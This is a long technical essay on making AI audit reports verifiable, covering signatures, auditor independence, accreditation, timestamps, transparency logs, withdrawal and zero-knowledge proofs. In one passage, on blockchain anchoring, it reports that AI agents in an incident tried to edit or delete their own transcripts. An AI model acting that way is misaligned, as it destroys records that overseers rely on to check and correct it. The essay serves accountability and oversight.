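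The public statements don't identify the weak schemes. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's choice of algorithms that 256-bit elliptic curves are likely broken or much weaker than experts believed. These include P-256 and the curve behind Ed25519, a popular signature scheme. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified the larger P-384 curve and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the new advisory would probably have named them with or without a new attack.

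Chrome's plans fit Valsorda's reading but don't prove it. The browser will stop trusting CA keys that use P-256 from 15 March 2027, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the two companies had planned to migrate several years later but have moved the date up to 2027.

An auditor doesn't have to decide who is right, because a post-quantum signature adds very little to the size of a report. These are the sizes in bytes:

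| Scheme | Basis | Public key | Signature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ed25519 | Elliptic curve | 32 | 64 |
| ML-DSA-65 | Lattices | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | Lattices | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Hash functions | 32 | 7,856 |

An ML-DSA-65 signature is about 52 times as long as an Ed25519 signature. The extra length matters for web servers, which send several signatures with each new connection, but hardly matters for a PDF report of several hundred kilobytes.

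*AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group advises organisations to use the highest security level their systems support, which favours ML-DSA-87 over ML-DSA-65. The group also encourages adding a second, unrelated signature. Ed25519 would be a poor choice for this if Valsorda is right. SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, is a better choice because its security rests on hash functions, and the link between the report and the declaration already depends on a hash function. SLH-DSA is slow to sign, but this matters little because auditors sign few reports.

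A post-quantum signature on the report doesn't help if the certificate authority (CA) still uses an elliptic-curve key, because a forger could break that key and certify a new ML-DSA key in the auditor's name. The whole certificate chain and the timestamps therefore have to move to post-quantum signatures too. The auditor can protect existing reports by adding a new signature or obtaining a new timestamp that covers the old file and its signature, but must do so before anyone can break the old scheme.

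### The friendly auditor

An operator can register a company, get it an LEI, a certificate and a domain, and have it sign a favorable report on the operator's own system. Every signature verifies, and neither the CA nor the LEI issuer has made a mistake, since the company exists and owns the key.

It is harder to tell when a real audit firm has a reason to please its client. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report on controls it helped to design. *Outsider Oversight* warns that conflicts of interest can compromise AI audits, as they have compromised audits of companies' environmental and social claims.

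One of several remedies tried in financial auditing is to disclose the auditor's fees and conflicts of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so an unfavourable opinion would have put both fees at risk. An AI audit report should state the audit fee, any other work for the operator, and the share of the auditor's income that comes from this client. In the EU, the auditor of a listed company must raise the matter with the client's audit committee if that share exceeds 15% for three years in a row. The report should also disclose any limits on publication, since non-disclosure agreements can restrict what outside testers share, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA notes.

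Rotating auditors brings in a new firm that has no reason to defend its predecessor's judgements. EU law generally makes listed companies change audit firms after ten years. AI systems change much faster than that, which may justify earlier rotation, but few firms are qualified to take over. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that people with the necessary skills often receive lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. An auditor hoping for such an offer has a conflict of interest even if the audit fee is small.

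Liability makes careless work expensive for the auditor, and a signature helps a claimant prove who issued the report. But many contracts make the auditor responsible only to the client, which leaves customers unable to sue, and an auditor that is a shell company has no money to pay damages. Heavy liability can also make honest auditors so cautious that they mark difficult claims as "not examined".

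An operator can also hire several auditors. If each has a 10% chance of confirming a false claim, and their errors are independent, three auditors will all confirm it only 0.1% of the time. The chance is higher if the operator picks all three because they are lenient. Who chooses and pays the auditors may therefore matter more than how many there are.

*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* calls for AI audits to be financed independently of the companies under audit. A two-year field experiment by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) in the Indian state of Gujarat is good evidence for this. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings.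 These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone contributed, and measuring smoke is easier than judging a language model.

Insurers could take over choosing the auditor in some cases. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told Kahn that insurers might require an audit before covering an AI company or a business that depends on AI. Since the insurer pays if the system causes damage, it has a reason to prefer auditors who find faults.

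### Accreditation as a signed statement

Most relying parties can't investigate auditors themselves. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, though independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of it. An accreditation body can examine auditors' competence and independence and publish a list of those it approves. Each entry can be a signed statement in the same format as a declaration or an audit report:

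```json
{
  "type": "auditor-accreditation",
  "accreditor": "Example Accreditation Board",
  "auditor": "Example Auditor Ltd",
  "auditor_keys": ["k_A"],
  "scope": ["customer-service chatbots"],
  "valid_from": "2026-07-01",
  "valid_until": "2028-06-30",
  "status_record": "web address"
}
```

k_A is the fingerprint of the auditor's public key. The relying party verifies the accreditor's signature, confirms that k_A matches the key that signed the audit report, and checks that the scope covers the system. It also checks that the accreditation was valid on the date of the report, which again requires independent evidence. Because the statement names the key, an attacker cannot impersonate an accredited auditor with only a mistaken certificate from a CA.

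If the accreditor revokes the statement, it should give a reason and the date from which the auditor's reports are suspect. An auditor that fails to pay its annual fee loses its accreditation from that day, but its earlier reports remain valid. If the accreditor finds in October that the auditor has been inventing test results since March, every report since March is suspect, including those with valid timestamps.

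The accreditor can also be incompetent or depend on fees from the firms it approves. Another body can accredit the accreditor, but at some point the relying party has to choose whom to trust, much as browser makers choose their root keys. A regulator or an insurer can publish its choice for others to adopt.

### How deep the audit went and who may perform it

Accreditation says nothing about how much of a particular system the auditor saw. The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose do grade this. Their paper accompanied the launch in January 2026 of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit organisation that Brundage founded. The paper describes the lower two AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in these terms, and *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* summarises the upper two:

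| Level | Duration | Access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off, and limited private information |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the system's internals, unredacted safety documents, staff interviews and some continuous monitoring |
| AAL-3 | Years | Nearly all internal information |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, over years | All internal information, with the aim of detecting deception |

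The paper urges developers of the most advanced models to undergo AAL-1 audits immediately and AAL-2 audits within a year. An AAL-2 audit should reveal negligence, selective reporting of results, and differences between a company's stated policies and its conduct.

A customer could use a level in the audit report to judge how much the auditor could have found, but not whether the auditor wanted to find it. An auditor who is friendly with the operator can have full access and still ignore problems. AVERI performs no audits, so it has no audit clients to please. But its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards for AI systems and has an interest in how auditors check them.

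The question of who may audit became more pressing with the White House accord of September 2026, under which six AI companies later agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. In *Fortune* on 6 November, Avani Desai objected that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of assessors' work.

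According to the article, Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments. Three days later, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also called for rules, partly to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Its author, Patrick Sullivan, is a vice-president at A-LIGN, which sells cybersecurity compliance audits, according to the company's staff profile, *Patrick Sullivan*. Both firms could gain business if new rules excluded their competitors. Their complaint is still reasonable, since Staufer and colleagues found that evaluation reports rarely disclose conflicts of interest.

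Deciding which skills the rules should require is harder. Assurance firms know how to examine controls and evidence, while technical evaluators know how models behave and how attackers exploit them. Desai accepts that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. Brundage suggested to Kahn that an audit team could combine staff from an established audit firm, a security-testing company and an AI safety non-profit, perhaps with an academic. Rules that accredit only whole firms would suit such a team badly, because its members work for different employers. An accreditor could instead approve individuals for particular kinds of work and require each audit report to name who did what. Desai warns that an expensive process would shut out smaller developers, and expensive accreditation could also exclude the small non-profits that Brundage suggested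 including.

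## Publishing, dating and withdrawing the records

Even when a competent, independent auditor has signed a report with the correct digest of a declaration, the operator can mislead people through the way it publishes the two documents. Three abuses survive a correct link:

- Backdating: an operator's chatbot gives harmful medical advice in May. The operator then writes a declaration that excludes medical use, dates it February and signs it. The signature is valid because a signer can write any date.
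- Showing different declarations to different people: the operator gives the regulator a declaration that excludes medical use and gives customers one that allows it. If each has its own genuine audit report, both pairs pass every check.
- Hiding a bad report: the operator publishes only its favourable audits.

### Trusted timestamps

A timestamp authority is an outside service that confirms that a document existed at a certain time. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out the standard procedure:

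1. The requester hashes the data and sends the authority the digest, the name of the hash function and, usually, a large random number called a nonce.
2. The authority adds the time and a unique serial number, and signs the result with a key that it uses for nothing else.
3. The requester checks the signature, the digest and the nonce. A matching nonce shows that the reply is new and that nobody has replayed an old one.

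The timestamping authority never sees the document, so an auditor can timestamp a confidential report. The auditor should send a digest of its signature, because a timestamp on the report alone doesn't show when the auditor signed it. Adams and colleagues recommend getting the timestamp within minutes or hours of signing.

A timestamp shows only that a document existed by a given date. An operator can't get a February timestamp in May, but it can get a new timestamp for an old declaration and present the declaration as recent. To show that a document is recent, its author can include something nobody could have predicted, such as that day's closing share prices.

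The timestamping authority can also cheat, or a thief can steal its key and backdate documents. Adams and colleagues suggest getting timestamps from two authorities, so that a forger would need both keys.

A more serious limitation of timestamps is that they are private. An operator could timestamp two declarations, one allowing medical use and one excluding it, and publish neither. After an accident, it could produce whichever one suited it, and nobody outside would know about the other.

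### Proving what is in a log

If relying parties accept only declarations that are in a public transparency log, an operator that issues two versions of a declaration has to enter both where anyone can find them. But the log's keeper might delete an entry later, perhaps as a favour to the operator. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe how to detect this without downloading the whole log in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. Their system records website certificates, but they note that the mechanism would work for any kind of data.

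The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, the same structure that can speed up the hashing of model weights. Here is a tree for eight entries, d0 to d7:

```
                   root
              /            \
         n0123              n4567
         /   \              /   \
      n01     n23        n45     n67
      / \     / \        / \     / \
    n0   n1 n2   n3    n4   n5 n6   n7
    |    |  |    |     |    |  |    |
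    d0   d1 d2   d3    d4   d5 d6   d7
```

Each digest in the bottom row covers one entry, for example n5 = H(0x00 ‖ d5). Each digest in the higher rows covers the two directly below it, for example n45 = H(0x01 ‖ n4 ‖ n5). The first byte, 0x00 or 0x01, distinguishes entries from pairs of digests. Without it, someone could pass off the 64 bytes n4 ‖ n5 as a log entry, because their hash would be n45. The keeper signs the root together with the number of entries.

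Suppose d5 is an operator's declaration. To prove that it is in the log, the keeper supplies an inclusion proof consisting of n4, n67 and n0123. A relying party who has d5 and the signed root computes:

```
n5    = H(0x00 ‖ d5)
n45   = H(0x01 ‖ n4 ‖ n5)
n4567 = H(0x01 ‖ n45 ‖ n67)
root  = H(0x01 ‖ n0123 ‖ n4567)
```

If the last value equals the signed root, d5 is in the log. The keeper could fake the proof only by finding a hash collision.

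The proof contains one digest for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A million entries fit in 20 levels (2^20 is 1,048,576), so the proof has at most 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. For a billion entries, it has at most 30 digests, or 960 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the keeper has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose a journalist saved the signed root yesterday, when the log had six entries. That root was H(0x01 ‖ n0123 ‖ n45). Today the log has eight entries, and the keeper supplies n45, n67 and n0123. The journalist recomputes yesterday's root from n0123 and n45, then today's root from all three digests. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged and in the same order, because editing or deleting any of them would change n0123 or n45 and yesterday's root would not match. For a million entries,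 this proof has at most 21 digests.

### When the log's keeper cheats

A keeper can still maintain two logs, one with the declaration meant for the regulator and the other with a different declaration meant for customers. Each group receives valid proofs, because each log is consistent with its own earlier versions. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't detect this, and conclude that users have to trust the log.

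To discover the trick, people from the two groups have to compare the roots they have received, which engineers call gossiping. Two signed roots for the same number of entries should be identical, so if they differ, the keeper's signatures are evidence that it gave the groups different records. Existing systems usually need a separate gossip network or a bulletin board that everyone trusts. *Fortress* (2026) explores using existing contacts instead, such as those between software publishers, vendors and users. The same could work for AI audits, since operators, auditors, insurers and regulators already exchange documents and could attach the latest root to each message.

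Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, used an automated prover to test which forms of checking identify the guilty party. An ordinary certificate log identifies a dishonest certificate authority only if the log itself is honest. Comparing roots exposes a dishonest log, but it doesn't show which certificate a user accepted or whether that certificate was false. To find out, a monitor (someone who regularly checks the log) needs the certificate itself. For users who opt in, Chrome sends a random selection of the certificates they encounter to a monitor run by Google. Users then have to trust the monitor, which, Treitz notes, could find a false certificate and do nothing about it.

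For the same reason, a relying party who suspects a double log should send a monitor the declaration as well as the root. Random checks work well against widespread deception. If each recipient of a false declaration sends it to a monitor with probability p, the chance that at least one of n recipients does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1% and there are 500 recipients, that chance is over 99%. But an operator that shows the false declaration to only one regulator faces just a 1% risk of detection, so a regulator should check every declaration it receives.

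### The SCITT architecture

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has a working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). Its general design for such logs, by Birkholz and colleagues, became a proposed standard in June 2026 as RFC 9943. An audit report enters the log as follows:

1. The auditor, as the issuer, turns the report into a signed statement. Its signed header names the issuer and the subject, an identifier for the system that the report concerns. If the report is too large or confidential to send, the auditor can sign a digest of it instead.
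2. The log service verifies the signature and checks that it accepts the issuer's certificate or other proof of identity.
3. It applies its registration policy, a set of further conditions for entry.
4. It adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, which is an inclusion proof with the service's signature. The auditor attaches the receipt to the unsigned part of the envelope.

A relying party who knows the service's public key can check the receipt offline. The sample receipt in the standard is for a log with eight entries and contains three digests, like the proof for d5 above. A SCITT service must register a statement before it releases the receipt. Website certificates usually come only with a log operator's signed promise to add them to the log, typically within 24 hours, and a dishonest operator can break that promise.

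The standard requires a CBOR-based envelope called COSE, so a service won't accept a declaration in a DSSE envelope. The operator can put the same bytes D into a COSE envelope and sign them again. The link to the audit report still works, as long as the auditor hashed D alone.

The service must also record its registration policy in the log, so whoever runs the log can't change the rules unnoticed. A log for AI audits might admit reports only from accredited auditors, which would keep out most invented reports. But an industry group that ran the log could use a strict policy to exclude critical auditors. The standard allows many independent logs, and an auditor can register the same report in several.

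If an operator and its auditor both use the same subject, such as "example-operator/support-assistant", searching for that subject finds all their registered statements, including any contradictory declarations for the same period. But Birkholz and colleagues say only that issuers "might agree" on a subject. An operator could therefore ask the auditor to file an unfavourable report under an obscure name. To prevent this, a log for AI audits should have a rule for forming the subject, for example from the company's legal-entity code and the product's public name.

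Birkholz and colleagues caution that the log makes dishonest issuers accountable but doesn't stop them. An operator that registers a false accuracy figure will still get a valid receipt, because registering a statement proves only that its issuer produced it.

The related standards are unfinished. In November 2026, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page showed that the programming interface for registering statements was in its final editing stage. It also listed 39 related drafts, many of them about recording the actions of AI agents.

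### Blockchain anchoring

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, so that no single organisation can easily rewrite it. Anchoring a document means writing its digest into the ledger. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes anchoring the records of AI agents, partly because agents in an incident at OpenAI that year had tried to edit or delete their own transcripts. The paper describes a design but doesn't test it.

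An anchor proves that a document existed no later than a certain time and that nobody has changed it since. According to Brömme, it doesn't prove who wrote the document, whether its contents are true or whether the record is complete. The order of entries can also mislead, because it may depend on transaction fees or confirmation times.

The three methods differ mainly in whom a relying party has to trust and what an outsider can find:

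| Method | Who could falsify the date | What an outsider can find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted timestamp | The authority, or a thief with its key | Nothing until the owner shows the timestamp |
| Transparency log | The log's keeper, or a thief with its key | All registered statements on a subject |
| Blockchain anchor | Whoever controls enough of the network | Digests, with no indication of what they refer to |

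An operator that anchors two contradictory declarations in a blockchain can still hide one of them, just as it can with timestamps. Blockchains are more useful for publishing a log's root. If the keeper anchors the root every day at an agreed place in the ledger, everyone sees the same root and the keeper can't maintain two logs undetected. One transaction covers every entry in the log, so the cost per document is tiny. Brömme suggests similar batching for large numbers of agent records.

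### Expiry and replacement

An expiry date is the simplest way to retire a document, because a relying party can check it offline. Choosing the date is harder, especially when the operator rents its model from a supplier who can change it at any time. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models to decide whether and how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, suppliers had retired two of the four models tested in September 2025, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still had the same dated identifier, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly. For example, its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size.

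The old audit was still right about the direction of this preference, which favoured elite universities in all 16 runs, across five suppliers, but its figures were out of date. As Facchini points out, nothing in an audit result shows that it has expired. Another model's preference grew significantly within five weeks. Suppliers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, in documentation that they could edit. Facchini therefore recommends a new audit whenever the model changes, and a record of the exact version behind every answer. An operator that rents its model should also set an expiry date, in case the supplier changes the model without saying so. An operator that runs its own copy of the weights decides when they change, so it doesn't have this problem.

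When an operator changes its system, it registers a new declaration under the same subject. The new declaration should contain the digest of the old one and the date it takes effect. The old one stays in the log, so an investigator can check what the operator was claiming on the day of an accident. Only the original issuer can replace a statement, so an operator can't substitute its own version of an audit report.

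Last year's declaration still matches last year's report, and both still have valid signatures and receipts. A customer who receives them from the operator won't notice that they are out of date unless their software searches the log for a newer declaration.

### Withdrawal, and what silence means

An issuer may also have to revoke a document that turns out to be wrong. To do so, it signs and registers a short notice:

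```json
{
  "type": "withdrawal",
  "issuer": "Example Auditor Ltd",
  "subject": "example-operator/support-assistant",
  "withdraws": { "sha256": "h_A" },
  "reason": "Test answers leaked to the operator before the audit",
  "unreliable_from": "2026-11-27"
}
```

As with a revoked accreditation, the reason and date of a withdrawal show which earlier decisions are in doubt. If the test answers leaked, the report was never reliable, but if the operator has only changed the model, the findings remain true of the old system. Under the rules Adams and colleagues set for timestamp authorities, an authority's old timestamps stay valid if it revokes its certificate and states that it has merely closed down. If it gives no reason, users must treat all of them as invalid. Relying parties should likewise treat an audit report as invalid if it is withdrawn without explanation.

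A relying party's software can ask a status service whether a document has been withdrawn. It may get no answer because the service is down or someone is blocking the connection. If the software then treats an audit report as valid, an operator whose report has been withdrawn can keep it in use by blocking the service. If the software treats the report as invalid, every outage makes it look as though honest operators' reports have been withdrawn.

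Short-lived signed status notes avoid most of this problem. Once a day, the auditor signs a note, valid for seven days, confirming that report h_A is still in force. The operator sends customers the latest note with the report, so their software doesn't have to contact anyone. An outage of a few days does no harm, and an operator that blocks or withholds new notes can make a withdrawn report appear valid for at most a week.

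Once the last note has expired, the relying party should treat the report's status as unknown. It should not rely on the report or accuse the operator of anything. How much this matters depends on the decision. Someone asking a chatbot about opening hours can carry on, but an insurer about to sign a contract should wait or telephone the auditor.

A log can't fully replace these notes. An inclusion proof can show that a withdrawal is in the log, but the tree described above provides no short proof that a withdrawal is absent. A relying party would have to search every entry or trust a monitor to do so. It would also need a recent root, because the keeper could supply one from before the withdrawal. Birkholz and colleagues leave open how parties should notify each other of changes, so a scheme for AI audits has to set its own rules for this.

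### Audits that nobody registered

A log can't reveal an audit that was never registered. This hardly matters for website certificates, because browsers reject unlogged certificates, so website owners want theirs in the log. But an operator with a bad audit report wants to keep it out of the log. If relying parties refuse to look at unregistered reports, they will ignore the bad report, as the operator hopes.

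Selective publication can make a false claim look well supported. Suppose each audit has a 20% chance of confirming a false claim. An operator that secretly commissions five independent audits then has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of getting at least one confirmation. The auditor who signed that confirmation may have acted honestly, without knowing about the other audits.

In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues recall that drug developers frequently buried evidence that their products did not work or had side effects. Most jurisdictions now require researchers to register a clinical trial's methods and analysis plan in advance. Carro and colleagues propose a similar protocol for AI evaluations, in which evaluators register their plan before testing and then explain any departures from it. They note that leading developers' recent reports on their own models give very limited information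 about whether the developers ran other tests and left out the results.

Auditors could register each engagement before the work begins:

```json
{
  "type": "audit-engagement",
  "auditor": "Example Auditor Ltd",
  "engagement_number": 58,
  "subject": "example-operator/support-assistant",
  "declaration": { "sha256": "h_D" },
  "test_plan": { "salted_sha256": "h_Q" },
  "starts": "2026-11-09",
  "report_due": "2027-01-31"
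}
```

If no report appears by the end of January, anyone searching for the subject will see that one is missing. The salted digest h_Q fixes the test plan without revealing it to the operator, and the auditor can publish the plan afterwards. Because the record also contains h_D, the operator can't quietly lower a promised accuracy figure once the first results arrive. Audits also end for innocent reasons, such as a cancelled product, so the auditor should close every engagement with a report or a signed explanation.

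Under some existing arrangements, a developer can withhold an audit's findings but not the fact that the audit took place. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) examine reviews in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to an AI developer. They discuss, as one option, an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings but still requires disclosure of the review's purpose and dates. A review by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI in July and August 2026 had comparable terms. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms. The evaluators still published a detailed report, which discussed the significance of the redactions.

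Charnock and colleagues warn that stating only that a review took place can create a false sense of security. Software should therefore display an audit whose report is overdue as "report missing", never as "audited". Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least quarterly, with limits on redaction like those Dario Amodei proposed for Anthropic.

Registration also has loopholes. An operator can pay for an informal "readiness review" and register a formal audit only when it expects to pass. It can also hire an auditor who agrees not to register. Accreditation bodies could close part of this gap by requiring auditors to register all such work and number their engagements in sequence. They could then compare the log with the auditors' invoices and require an explanation for any missing number. Work done by an unaccredited firm under a confidentiality agreement would still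 stay hidden unless a law required registration or a whistleblower came forward.

### Finding the reports

Published audit reports can be hard to find, which has been a problem with the hiring-software audits that New York City requires. In *Automated Discovery Of Audit Reports (audits.json)*, Gillmor and Gerchick (2025) of the American Civil Liberties Union propose that every organisation list its audits in a file called audits.json, at a standard location on its website.

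The file has two parts. The "audits" part lists each report's short name, title, publication date and download links. The "operations" part lists the organisation's activities, such as job advertisements, with the short names of the relevant audits and links to the rules that apply. In the draft's example, a company uses a program called Fizz to rank CVs for four jobs and another called Sparkle to analyse videos for two of them. A researcher's software can read the file and match each job with its audits without searching the website.

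The file contains no digests or signatures, so the organisation can still swap a PDF, misdate it or leave it out. Gillmor and Gerchick describe discovery as only the first step, and they don't try to establish which company owns a website. Their draft was due to expire on 7 June 2026.

Adding the missing information would be easy, because the draft's formal definition of the file doesn't forbid extra fields. An operator could add the digest and the log receipt to each entry:

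```json
"support-assistant-2026": {
  "title": "Audit of the support assistant, version 4",
  "date": "2026-11-27",
  "urls": ["web address of the report"],
  "sha256": "h_A",
  "subject": "example-operator/support-assistant",
  "receipt": "web address of the receipt"
}
```

A reader's software could then detect a replaced PDF and search the log by subject for reports that the operator left off its list.

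## Proving claims while the model and the report stay confidential

An auditor can keep a report confidential and still enter it in a transparency log by registering only its digest, h_A. An outsider may later need one fact from the report. Suppose an insurer asks whether the operator trained its system on medical records. The operator is willing to answer, but the answer is in a 60-page report that also describes its filters. It can't send only the relevant page, because h_A is computed from the whole file and the insurer couldn't check one page against it.

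### Hashing each field separately

The auditor can instead split the report into fields and hash each one. A plain digest, H(field_i), doesn't keep a short answer secret. If the field can only be "yes" or "no", an outsider can compute H("yes") and H("no") and see which one matches. An accuracy figure between 0.0% and 100.0%, reported to one decimal place, takes at most 1,001 guesses.

The auditor therefore hashes each field together with a salt, which is random data of at least 128 bits:

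c_i = H(salt_i, field_i)

An outsider now has to try 2^128 salts for every possible answer. To reveal the field, the operator gives the insurer field_i and salt_i, and the insurer recomputes c_i. Cryptographers call c_i a commitment, because the operator can't later open it as a different answer without finding a hash collision. Each field needs its own salt, because otherwise revealing one field would give the insurer the salt for all of them, and the insurer could then guess the other short answers.

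The auditor can arrange the commitments in a Merkle tree, as a transparency log does with its entries, and sign only the root. To reveal one field of a 16-field report, the operator sends the insurer the value, its salt and four digests (128 bytes). The insurer recomputes the root and checks the signature. The digests reveal nothing about the other fields, because each depends on salts that the insurer doesn't have.

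Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, set out a standard called SD-JWT that does without the tree. The signed document simply lists the digests of the hidden fields. For each field there is a separate piece of text, the disclosure, which an earlier draft, IETF's *SD-JWT* (2025), defines as an encoded list of three items:

```json
["random salt", "trained_on_medical_records", "no"]
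```

The holder of the document passes on only the disclosures it wants to reveal. The recipient hashes each one exactly as received, with no need for a canonical form, and checks that the hash is in the signed list. For an audit report, the auditor would issue the document and the operator would hold it. *SPICE SD-CWT* (Prorock, Steele and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to CBOR and COSE, the formats that SCITT logs use.

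A flat list is simpler than a tree and takes little space for a few dozen fields. A tree is better when an auditor commits separately to each of 1,000 test results. Proving one result then takes 10 digests (320 bytes), while a flat list would hold 1,000 digests (32,000 bytes).

### A register of AI systems with hidden fields

*Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026), one person's Internet-Draft dated 16 August 2026, applies salted commitments to a register of an organisation's AI systems. Each system's record has about 25 possible fields. Some are public by default, including the system's purpose, the model's identity and the degree of human oversight. Others, including the categories of data, the companies that process it and how long the operator keeps it, appear only as commitments. Each entry contains the digest of the previous entry. The register's keeper signs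 the latest digest at least daily, has an outside service timestamp it and deposits a copy in an independent archive.

Reilly computes each commitment as c = H(name ‖ 0x00 ‖ salt ‖ 0x00 ‖ value). Including the name stops an operator from presenting the "no" in one field as the "no" in another. The zero bytes mark where each part ends, but a random salt can also contain a zero byte (about 6% of 16-byte salts do). The draft sets only a minimum salt length, so a dishonest operator could build a string that splits in two places and later open it as either of two values. One of the values would have to contain a zero byte, which limits the attack, and a fixed salt length would prevent it.

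To answer a customer's question, the operator signs a response that names the customer and contains the values, salts and Merkle paths. According to the draft, a leaked response can be traced to the customer named in it. This works only against a careless leaker, because the values and salts are the same for every recipient and anyone can check them against the public register without the customer's name or the operator's signature.

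Nobody may delete an entry from the register, but the operator can still erase data. To do so, the operator destroys the value and its salt, including the backups, and adds an entry naming the erased field. The commitment stays in place, so every later digest still matches, and a reader in 2034 can confirm that the field existed and that nobody changed it.

The draft is inconsistent about whether outsiders can still guess an erased value. According to one passage, they can if only a few values are possible. According to another, nobody can test guesses without the salt, which is correct if the operator has destroyed every copy. If a forgotten backup of the salts survives, someone with access to it could find the value of a yes-or-no field in at most two guesses. Anyone who received the value before it was erased also still has it. Reilly knows of no jurisdiction that has settled whether leaving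 a salted digest behind counts as erasure, and advises operators to keep personal data out of the register.

An operator could also abuse erasure to destroy evidence. For example, shortly before a lawsuit, it could erase the record's evaluations field, which holds the digests of the evaluation reports. The register would show the time of the erasure and the stated reason, but not what the field had contained. For fields without personal data, the auditor should keep a copy of the values and salts.

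### Revealing only the flattering fields

Suppose an auditor confirms three of an operator's claims and rejects two. If each verdict has its own commitment, the operator can send customers only the three confirmations, and every check will pass. Selective disclosure therefore lets the operator hide the rejections, which an ordinary signature over the whole list would prevent.

Requiring an operator to record a field, the usual response, is much weaker than requiring the operator to disclose it. Under Reilly's rules, software must reject a record that lacks the data categories, but the operator can refuse to reveal what that field contains. The evaluations field is optional and hidden by default. For linked declarations and audit reports, the evaluations field should be both mandatory and public.

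In SD-JWT, the issuer decides which fields anyone can read. The auditor, as issuer, should leave readable the number of claims, the number of verdicts of each kind, the expiry date and who paid for the audit. If an operator then discloses three confirmations but withholds two rejections, readers can still see that there were two rejections. The auditor should put each verdict and its reservations in one field, because the operator can't disclose only part of a field.

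It also helps readers to know which fields are hidden. Reilly's records list the names of hidden fields, so an insurer can ask for "special_categories" (sensitive personal data) and draw its own conclusion from a refusal. SD-JWT puts the name inside the disclosure, so the reader sees only an unlabelled digest. Field names can also reveal information, such as the fact that a system has subprocessors. To avoid this, the draft suggests giving every record the same set of fields, with padding where one doesn't apply.

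### What a zero-knowledge proof is

Selective disclosure can reveal what an auditor wrote, but it can't show that a secret model gives a certain answer. This can be done with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball, which look identical to Ben because he is colour-blind. Ann wants to convince him that they differ without revealing which is red. Ben holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann says whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times, and Ann is right every time. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which is red.

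For software, *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* writes the statement as C(x, w) = y. C is a computation, x and y are its public input and output, and w is the secret, such as a model's weights. A typical proof works like this:

1. A compiler turns the model into additions and multiplications of whole numbers. Other operations, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, become lookups in a fixed table.
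2. The prover runs the model, records every intermediate value, and commits to this record.
3. The rules that the values must obey become equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. If the verifier picks a point at random from N possibilities, a false equation passes with a probability of at most d/N. With d at one million and N at 2^124, this is about 2^-104.
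4. The prover mixes random numbers into the polynomials, so that the values at the checked points reveal nothing about the weights.
5. To avoid a conversation, the prover derives the "random" points from a hash of its commitments. It can't choose convenient points, because changing the record changes them.

The result is a file that anyone can check later, much as they would check a signature.

### Tying the proof to the audited model

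A proof that some secret weights produce the answer y is useless on its own, because a dishonest operator could make up weights that do. The proof must also show that the weights match a published commitment. If the declaration contains that commitment, the proof and the audit report concern the same model.

Proof systems usually use their own kind of commitment to the weights instead of h_W, the ordinary SHA-256 digest, because SHA-256 shuffles individual bits, which takes many additions and multiplications to express. The operator therefore has to declare both the commitment and h_W, and the auditor has to compute both from the same files.

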